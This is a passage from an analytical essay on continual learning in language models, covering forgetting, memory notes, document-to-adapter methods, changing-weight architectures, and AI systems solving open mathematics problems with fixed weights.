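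The saxophone is a favourable example for Patel because playing it, unlike editing, depends on physical skill, as H.M.'s mirror tracing did. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the result, its later suggestions improved, but the improvement was gone by the next session. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that one could get around this by saving such examples and putting them into the context next time. An example can convey a style that nobody has managed to describe. Mowshowitz also thought companies had barely tried, compared with the years they often spend training a new employee before that person becomes profitable.

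Other replies concerned how long a solution would take. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to speed up AI research before then. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt shared Patel's rough timeline but thought reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each experience, but these are differences of degree. Such differences can still be decisive. TTT-Discover, for example, made 25,600 attempts at one problem.

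Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Dwarkesh Patel expected slower progress. On his website, Dwarkesh Podcast, he forecast that companies would soon release something they called continual learning, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) adds that companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. Patel argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. But companies could also have a more modest aim, since a model that has practised enough common tasks in advance can be very useful without learning on the job.

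### Why new training damages old skills

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on its experiences after release, but this causes problems even in a model with two weights.

Suppose the model estimates café bills. It has one weight for coffee and one for cake, both starting at 0, and adds up the weights of the items ordered. It first learns that a coffee and a cake together cost 6. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until each reaches 3. Then it learns that a coffee alone costs 1. Training lowers the coffee weight from 3 to 1 and leaves the cake weight at 3, because the order contains no cake. The model now gives the right price for a coffee, but it estimates 4 for a coffee and a cake, which it used to get right.

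Weights of 1 and 5 would fit both examples. Training on the second example alone doesn't find them, because the error it reduces has nothing to do with cake. If the program alternated between the two examples, each would correct the error caused by the other, and the weights would approach 1 and 5.

Training a network on something new can make it lose what it learned before. Researchers first noticed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Language models have billions of weights, and many of them contribute to more than one skill. An update on a few recent conversations reduces the errors in those conversations without accounting for its effect on other abilities that use the same weights. A small sample can also be unrepresentative. If the last ten users all wanted short answers, training on their conversations could make the model curt with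 everyone.

According to one theory of human memory, the brain avoids this by alternating too. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, and the cortex then learns it gradually, mixed in with other experiences. Machine learning researchers have borrowed the idea as "replay", which mixes old examples into new training, but storing and repeating them becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Other methods protect the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, penalise changes in the model's behaviour, or confine training to a small adapter. TTT-Discover uses the last two.

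*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers spent too long on forgetting, and studied it in networks that were too small. Larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks tend to change different weights. Broad earlier training also reduces forgetting. Developers train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Even when performance on an old task collapses, much of the knowledge may remain in the network, and retraining the last layers can recover it. The essay also treats "loss of plasticity", in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning new tasks, as less of a problem, because standard techniques already reduce it considerably. It argues that getting earlier learning to help with later learning is harder.

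Transformer reports a more pessimistic finding, that forgetting is as inevitable as ever and may even be worse in larger language models. The success of staged training is good evidence that forgetting can be managed. But developers choose the data for each stage, and they can mix in older material and test the model before releasing it. A model that updated itself after every working day would have none of these protections unless someone built them in.

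### A cheat sheet that the model writes

Written notes avoid forgetting of this kind, because the weights don't change. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave a model a set of notes that it carries from one problem to the next. For problem i, with notes Mᵢ,

answerᵢ = Generate(problemᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Curate(Mᵢ, problemᵢ, answerᵢ).

The same model does both jobs with different prompts. As curator, it saves strategies and code snippets that seem useful, corrects or deletes bad entries, and keeps the notes short. It is never given the correct answers, so it must assess whether a solution worked without them. A second version looks up the three most similar earlier problems and revises the notes before answering.

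The clearest success came from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries all the combinations. It saved the program in its notes and used it on nearly every later puzzle.

The table shows the share of correct answers. In the "no memory" column, the model gets the more detailed instructions from the cheat-sheet version, but its notes stay empty. The last column shows the better score from the two versions with notes. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and the last two tests contain advanced science and engineering questions.

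| Test | Model | Basic prompt | Better prompt, no memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 19.0% | 99.0% |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2020–24 | GPT-4o | 9.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6% | 60.1% | 68.7% |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering | GPT-4o | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

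Suzgun and colleagues stress that Claude's AIME 2024 score more than doubled. Half of that gain came from the better prompt, and the other half, four of the 30 questions, came from the notes. On the Game of 24, Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never found the method that made GPT-4o nearly perfect, so its notes contained little of use. Smaller models did even worse, filling their notes with flawed strategies they couldn't fix.

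The cheat sheet can therefore store methods as well as facts, much as Soar accumulated rules. A stored method helps with further problems of the same kind, but that doesn't mean the model can solve a new kind. GPT-4o already knew how to write a program that tries every combination, and it learned to use that approach for these problems. These models are old, and current ones may write much better notes, but the results don't show that earlier lessons make an unfamiliar subject easier.

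Notes also take up space. *When Memories Get Good* (2026) imagines a model with a context of a million tokens that needs half of it for its current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, it fills the other half in 50 days. The essay suggests that by then the developer may have released a better model, which could take over the notes and compress them. The real gains in intelligence would still come from new models. Compression can also discard something important. Patel complained that Claude Code, a programming agent, often undid an optimisation he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for it. Zvi suggested writing the reason into the code as a comment, where the model would see it before making the change.

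### Turning a document into weights

Another approach moves what is in the context into the weights. In context distillation, a training program has the model answer questions about a document with the document in its context. It then trains an adapter so that the model gives the same answers without the document. In other words, it tries to make

P(answer | question, θ + adapter) ≈ P(answer | question, document, θ).

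This can take minutes for each document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to produce the adapter directly. The original model processes the document once, and the second network turns the resulting activations into a LoRA adapter in less than a second. For longer documents, it makes an adapter for each part and joins them. The second network has to be trained beforehand, on 20 million texts according to the slides for *Doc-to-LoRA*.

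In a simple test, the researchers hid a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in a long text and asked a small model for the number. The model can read only about 8,000 tokens at once, but with the adapter it answered almost perfectly for texts of up to 40,000 tokens. The second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens.

Realistic questions were harder. On one set of questions about long documents, the adapter kept 85.7% of the score that the model achieved with the document in its context, and took 0.2 seconds to make. Ordinary context distillation with 25 practice questions kept 74.5% and took nearly eight minutes. On a standard reading test, the adapter kept 82.5%. The adapter is a fast and compact way to store a document, but a model that can read the document usually does better.

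One result bears on Lee's worry about knowledge that nobody can put into words. Charakorn and colleagues took activations from a model that can process images and used them to make adapters for a text-only model. The text-only model then sorted photographs into ten categories with 75% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Nobody had described the photographs in words, so an adapter can evidently carry information that never existed as text.

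These adapters still mostly store the content of particular documents. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to a much larger model, with 284 billion parameters. Given the correct text so far, the model with the adapter correctly predicts the next token of an unseen document 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without it. This measures recall, and *Internalizer* leaves tests on real tasks for later. Other researchers are trying to store skills. *vSFT* (2026) mentions work that turns an agent's skills into adapters, and itself uses such a network to update an agent in response to a supervisor's comments. Such comments are close to the feedback Patel wanted to give. To show that this method makes an agent more capable in general, researchers would have to test the updated agent on kinds of work that neither the comments nor the earlier training covered.

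A reader of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* raised Doc-to-LoRA as evidence against Byrnes. Byrnes called it a cool idea but not what he means by "real" continual learning, which has to show his three marks. The training goal above supports him, even though Doc-to-LoRA changes the weights, where he insists understanding has to be. The adapter learns to imitate the model with the document in its context, so if the model can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook when reading it, the adapter has no better understanding to copy.

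Another reader suggested that much larger adapters, updated repeatedly, might hold the knowledge of a whole new field. Byrnes doubts that any closed system of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. When a reader cited a recent system as a reason to think otherwise, he declined to argue further and said that time would tell.

### Networks designed to keep changing

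Some researchers build networks in which part of the weights change whenever the network is in use. Google's Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a language model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that this memory learns to return a value when it receives a key, and that it changes most when the text is surprising. With a single memory weight m, and leaving out a term that carries over some of the previous change, the update is

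new m = (1 − f) × m + s × (value − m × key) × key,

where f controls forgetting and s is the step size. Suppose m is 2, f is 0.1, s is 0.5 and the key is 1. If the value is 5, the memory expected 2 and was wrong by 3, so m rises to 3.3. If the value is 2, there is no surprise, and m only fades to 1.8. In Titans, ordinary training before release teaches the network which keys and values to use and how quickly to forget.

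Titans was tested mainly on finding and combining facts in very long texts. After fine-tuning, it stayed above 90% accuracy on one such test with a million tokens. The largest version had only 760 million parameters.

Nested Learning, by the same team, extends the idea to a range of speeds. Its model, Hope, has some blocks of weights that change after short stretches of text and others that change more slowly, so new information can affect the fast blocks at once while the slow ones preserve what came before. This resembles a proposal in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* to remove the sharp boundary between context and weights. Connections in the brain also change at different speeds, over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime.

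In one experiment, the team replaced blocks of a Llama 3 model with blocks that change at different speeds, then had it learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model learning only from its context lost most of its ability in the first language once it started learning the second. With three speeds, the modified model did almost as well as when it learned a single language.

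Translation is a skill, so this experiment tests more than finding a number in a long text does. But it measured whether the model kept the first language, not whether learning it made the second easier. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He pointed out that the model still needs people to supply neatly prepared data, whereas a person works out what to learn from. Ali Behrouz, who led the work, said he doubted the method was enough by itself.

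End-to-end test-time training is closer to an ordinary transformer. As the model reads, it keeps training some of its weights to predict the next token, so those weights store information from the text. This too is mainly a way to handle long contexts, and remembering a long document better doesn't necessarily make a model better at new kinds of problems.

Keeping such changes for the next problem also costs money. Companies run language models cheaply because thousands of users share the same weights. If each user's model changes, the company has to store and run a separate version for every user. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that the first uses will be updates that many people can share, or custom models for firms that would pay for an assistant trained on their code and procedures.

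### Safety tests on a model that keeps changing

Developers test a model's safety before they release it. If models keep learning after that, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos, according to Transformer. Transformer adds that malicious users could teach such a model to be racist, and that even well-meaning users might make it forget its original training. Liu warned that when several learning systems run at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a similar problem for alignment research that assumes frozen weights. Notes and separate adapters leave the tested weights intact, so a developer can remove them and return to the original model. But they can change what the model does while they are in use, so testing only the original model isn't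 enough.

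## Are hard open problems being solved without changing the weights?

In 2026, AI systems settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. In the best-documented cases, the model solved each problem within a few days, with its weights fixed. If the proofs hold up, they are strong evidence against the claim that solving hard problems requires a lasting change in the solver. But as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out, the most impressive results came from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about their methods.

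### A proof in under an hour

OpenAI timed one such result to the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for about 50 years. The conjecture is about graphs, which are points joined by lines called edges. It is that if removing any single edge would never split off part of a graph, then the graph has a collection of closed loops that together cover every edge exactly twice.

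The frame of a cube is an easy case because every edge lies between two faces, so the closed loops around the six faces cover each edge twice. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* restates the known result that a similar construction works for any graph without bridges that can be drawn on paper with no lines crossing. Graphs that can't be drawn this way have no faces to use.

The model ran 64 subagents in parallel and took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The prompt, which OpenAI published in *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*, defines the terms and asks the model to resolve the conjecture completely. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that it also told the model not to give up. Since the proof came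 from prompting a model that was ready for release, the weights presumably stayed fixed. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations. His praise is encouraging, but it isn't a formal check of the proof.

If the 64 subagents worked separately, this was close to best-of-64. If they shared what they had tried, one subagent's dead end could have redirected the others, and the group would have been learning through its shared context. A single announced success also doesn't show how many other conjectures the model had failed to prove.

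### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI's benchmark avoids that last difficulty by fixing the problems in advance and reporting every result. Adamczewski and Bloom describe it in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, and from 652 that were still open, he chose those he considered hardest and most interesting. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark states them as 68 conjectures in Lean, and a model has to prove or disprove each one.

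The model works alone on each problem, with a limit of 72 hours and $300, and its weights do not change during the process. It can run programs, keep notes, delegate to subagents and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it has no internet access.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups, which brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The table covers every attempt on the five problems Astra solved.

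| Problem | Subject | Solved in | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Graphs that are almost two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | Trees contained in graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
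| 571 | Graphs that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five problems. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the others, and all of them failed. If each of those attempts had a 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would have been about 97%. So most of the problems on the list were well beyond Astra's ability, and a few more attempts at each would have made little difference.

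The scores may understate what Astra can do, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's earlier disproof of another Erdős conjecture, on unit distances, took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a much larger release by OpenAI.

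### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the press almost all of the results came from one agent answering one prompt.

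OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is about nine families per hundred problems, but this isn't a success rate, because some families contain only partial progress and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the failures too.

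It is less clear here than for Epoch AI's benchmark whether the weights stayed fixed. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, reports that the model began training on 28 August and had solved more than 100 open problems within a month. Giving one prompt to one agent leaves little room for retraining on the problem at hand. But OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the training included attempts at the same open problems or close relatives of them. If it did, some of these results might come more from practice like AlphaProof's than from reasoning with fixed weights. OpenAI also hasn't published the prompts or named the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

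Within a day of release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, the same share as in October. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

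Even a Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean. In September, OpenAI's model produced a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs.

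More than 10,000 agents worked on that solution for 88 hours, sending nearly three million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens, according to a report that Rai cites. The agents could read what others had found, so this process was quite different from best-of-10,000. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it.

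### Did a failed attempt change a later one?

Newman describes guessing, finding a counterexample and changing course on his olympiad problem. A similar account from a model would show whether it learned from its failures or just kept trying different things.

OpenAI has published accounts of its model's thinking for ten results it announced in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes them as the model's own reconstructions of how the ideas developed. A reconstruction can show how the parts of a proof fit together, but it may leave out dead ends or make them look more instructive than they were. The October release includes abridged summaries of the reasoning for ten result families.

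The transcripts Epoch AI has published are better material because they contain the model's reasoning and the code it ran during the attempt. A researcher could find a point where Astra dropped an approach, delete the failed work from the context and let the model continue. If Astra usually went back to the same approach, it had been learning from the failed work. Shah used a similar method to find the step that caused an agent's mistake.

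The repeated solutions at least show what happens without learning between attempts. Problem 126 is about how few primes can divide the sums of all pairs in a set of n whole numbers. For 1, 3 and 5, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, and only the primes 2 and 3 divide them. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of primes is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra's four proofs contain three apparently distinct arguments, which give lower bounds proportional to n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2).

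A mathematician who had proved the weakest of these bounds would probably try to improve it next. Astra's attempts presumably each started from scratch, since Adamczewski and Bloom describe no exchange between attempts. But within an attempt, Astra worked for at least eight hours before it had a proof, which is plenty of time to learn from failures.

### Research that nobody can check in Lean

The record is weaker for research that lacks such a clear test of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents unpublished questions from AI research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two case studies are too few to establish how often agents would fail, but they show that an agent can complete all the practical steps of a project without producing research that experts accept.

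OpenAI reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The reason is more likely the lack of a checker than the length of the tasks, since one of Astra's solutions to problem 1 took 84 hours without human guidance. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, made a similar point about the August results, according to eWeek. He said that mathematics, unlike cancer research and most real decisions, offers right-or-wrong feedback and unlimited practice problems.

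If people intervened to correct the same kind of mistake again and again, they were making up for the agent's failure to learn. But if they mostly made choices that the agent was unable or not allowed to make, a better learner would have needed their help just as often.

People also still do part of the work in mathematics. Bloom chose the Erdős problems, and Erdős had already come up with the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that it is often much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. The October release may be an exception, because some mathematicians suspect the model came up with the questions itself. They found the questions too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, to have come from people. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae.

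### Why fixed weights were enough

Astra may have known so much beforehand that it had little left to learn. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood complained that OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture drew on ideas very similar to some in the literature without crediting them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents the ten August results as solving problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers by people had already advanced one of them, a question about "non-sofic" groups.

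Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, said that another model, Claude Fable, reproduced roughly half of the August solutions within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, argues that often the only obstacle was that nobody had asked a model to try. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 each. Willison (2026) observed that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. If a developer tries thousands of problems, it will find the ones that happen to be close to what the model already knows.

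But prior knowledge is at most part of the explanation. Astra needed between 5 and 19 hours for problem 74, so it wasn't simply recalling an answer. Claude Fable solved none of the 68 problems that Bloom chose without knowing which ones AI could solve. To measure how much knowledge contributes, a developer could train a model without the papers closest to a problem and see whether it still solves it. Removing the searchable library from the harness wouldn't be enough, since the model was trained on many of the same papers. In an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski found that the library made no difference to accuracy.

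The hours of work might themselves be a form of learning, with the lessons stored in the context. Epoch AI's costs allow a rough check. One attempt with a $300 limit costs as much as six attempts with a $50 limit. If the model learns nothing as it goes, six short attempts should do about as well as one long one. Only one of the six solutions to problem 74 cost less than $50. At that rate, six short attempts would have solved it with a probability of

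1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 67%,

while all six of the actual attempts succeeded. The cheapest solution to problem 126 cost $154, so short attempts would probably never have solved it.

This suggests that uninterrupted work matters, but some of the cost comes from writing a long proof in Lean, which takes time even if the model learns nothing. A model told it had only $50 might also have worked differently. A better experiment would give Astra the full budget but erase its context and notes every hour, keeping only the Lean code it had already verified. If Astra still solved problem 126 as reliably, learning from its failures couldn't have mattered much. *OEIS Open* also tested an agent with persistent memory, subagents and a to-do list. That agent solved no more conjectures than a basic agent did, so the information a model needed, at least for those conjectures, apparently fitted into its ordinary context.

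Running many attempts in parallel can replace learning when each has a reasonable chance of success. This seems to have helped with problems 548 and 571, which Astra solved in one of three attempts, but not with the 56 problems on which it failed every time. If one agent produced most of the October results from one prompt, they didn't depend on parallel agents either. For the cycle double cover proof and Navier–Stokes, OpenAI could run the same number of agents on the same total budget, but without letting them exchange messages. If they did as well, the number of agents would explain the success, but if they did much worse, the original agents must have been learning from one another.

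Finally, the solved problems may not have needed any new concepts. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed. Astra's short proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, shows how hard it is to judge whether a problem needed new concepts. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, and the conjecture is that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, for any k up to n.

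Astra's proof arranges the graph's points in every possible order, v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. It counts the pairs of an order and a position j for which an edge joins v₁ to vⱼ. If the graph has m edges, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! such pairs. By an inductive argument, the count is also at most

C(T) + (k − 2)n!,

where C(T) is the number of pairs for which the points v₁ to vⱼ contain a copy of the tree T starting at v₁. If the graph doesn't contain T, then C(T) is 0. That leaves 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. So a graph with more edges than that must contain T.

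C(T) plays a similar role to Cook's redefined pigeons. Astra built it entirely from old ideas (orders, edges and counting), and the proof becomes short once someone thinks of it. If such a quantity counts as a new concept, a model with fixed weights can form one, but if only something like the invention of linear algebra counts, none of these five solutions clearly qualifies.

Mathematicians will learn more as they study the proofs. Bloom has already restated Astra's solution to problem 1 in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural than the model's version. OpenAI lists five papers that build on the unit-distance disproof, which suggests that others found something useful in it, whether or not the idea was new. For the Erdős–Sós proof, one could give weaker models only the definition of C(T). If GPT-5.5 could then finish the proof, finding that definition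 was probably the hard part.
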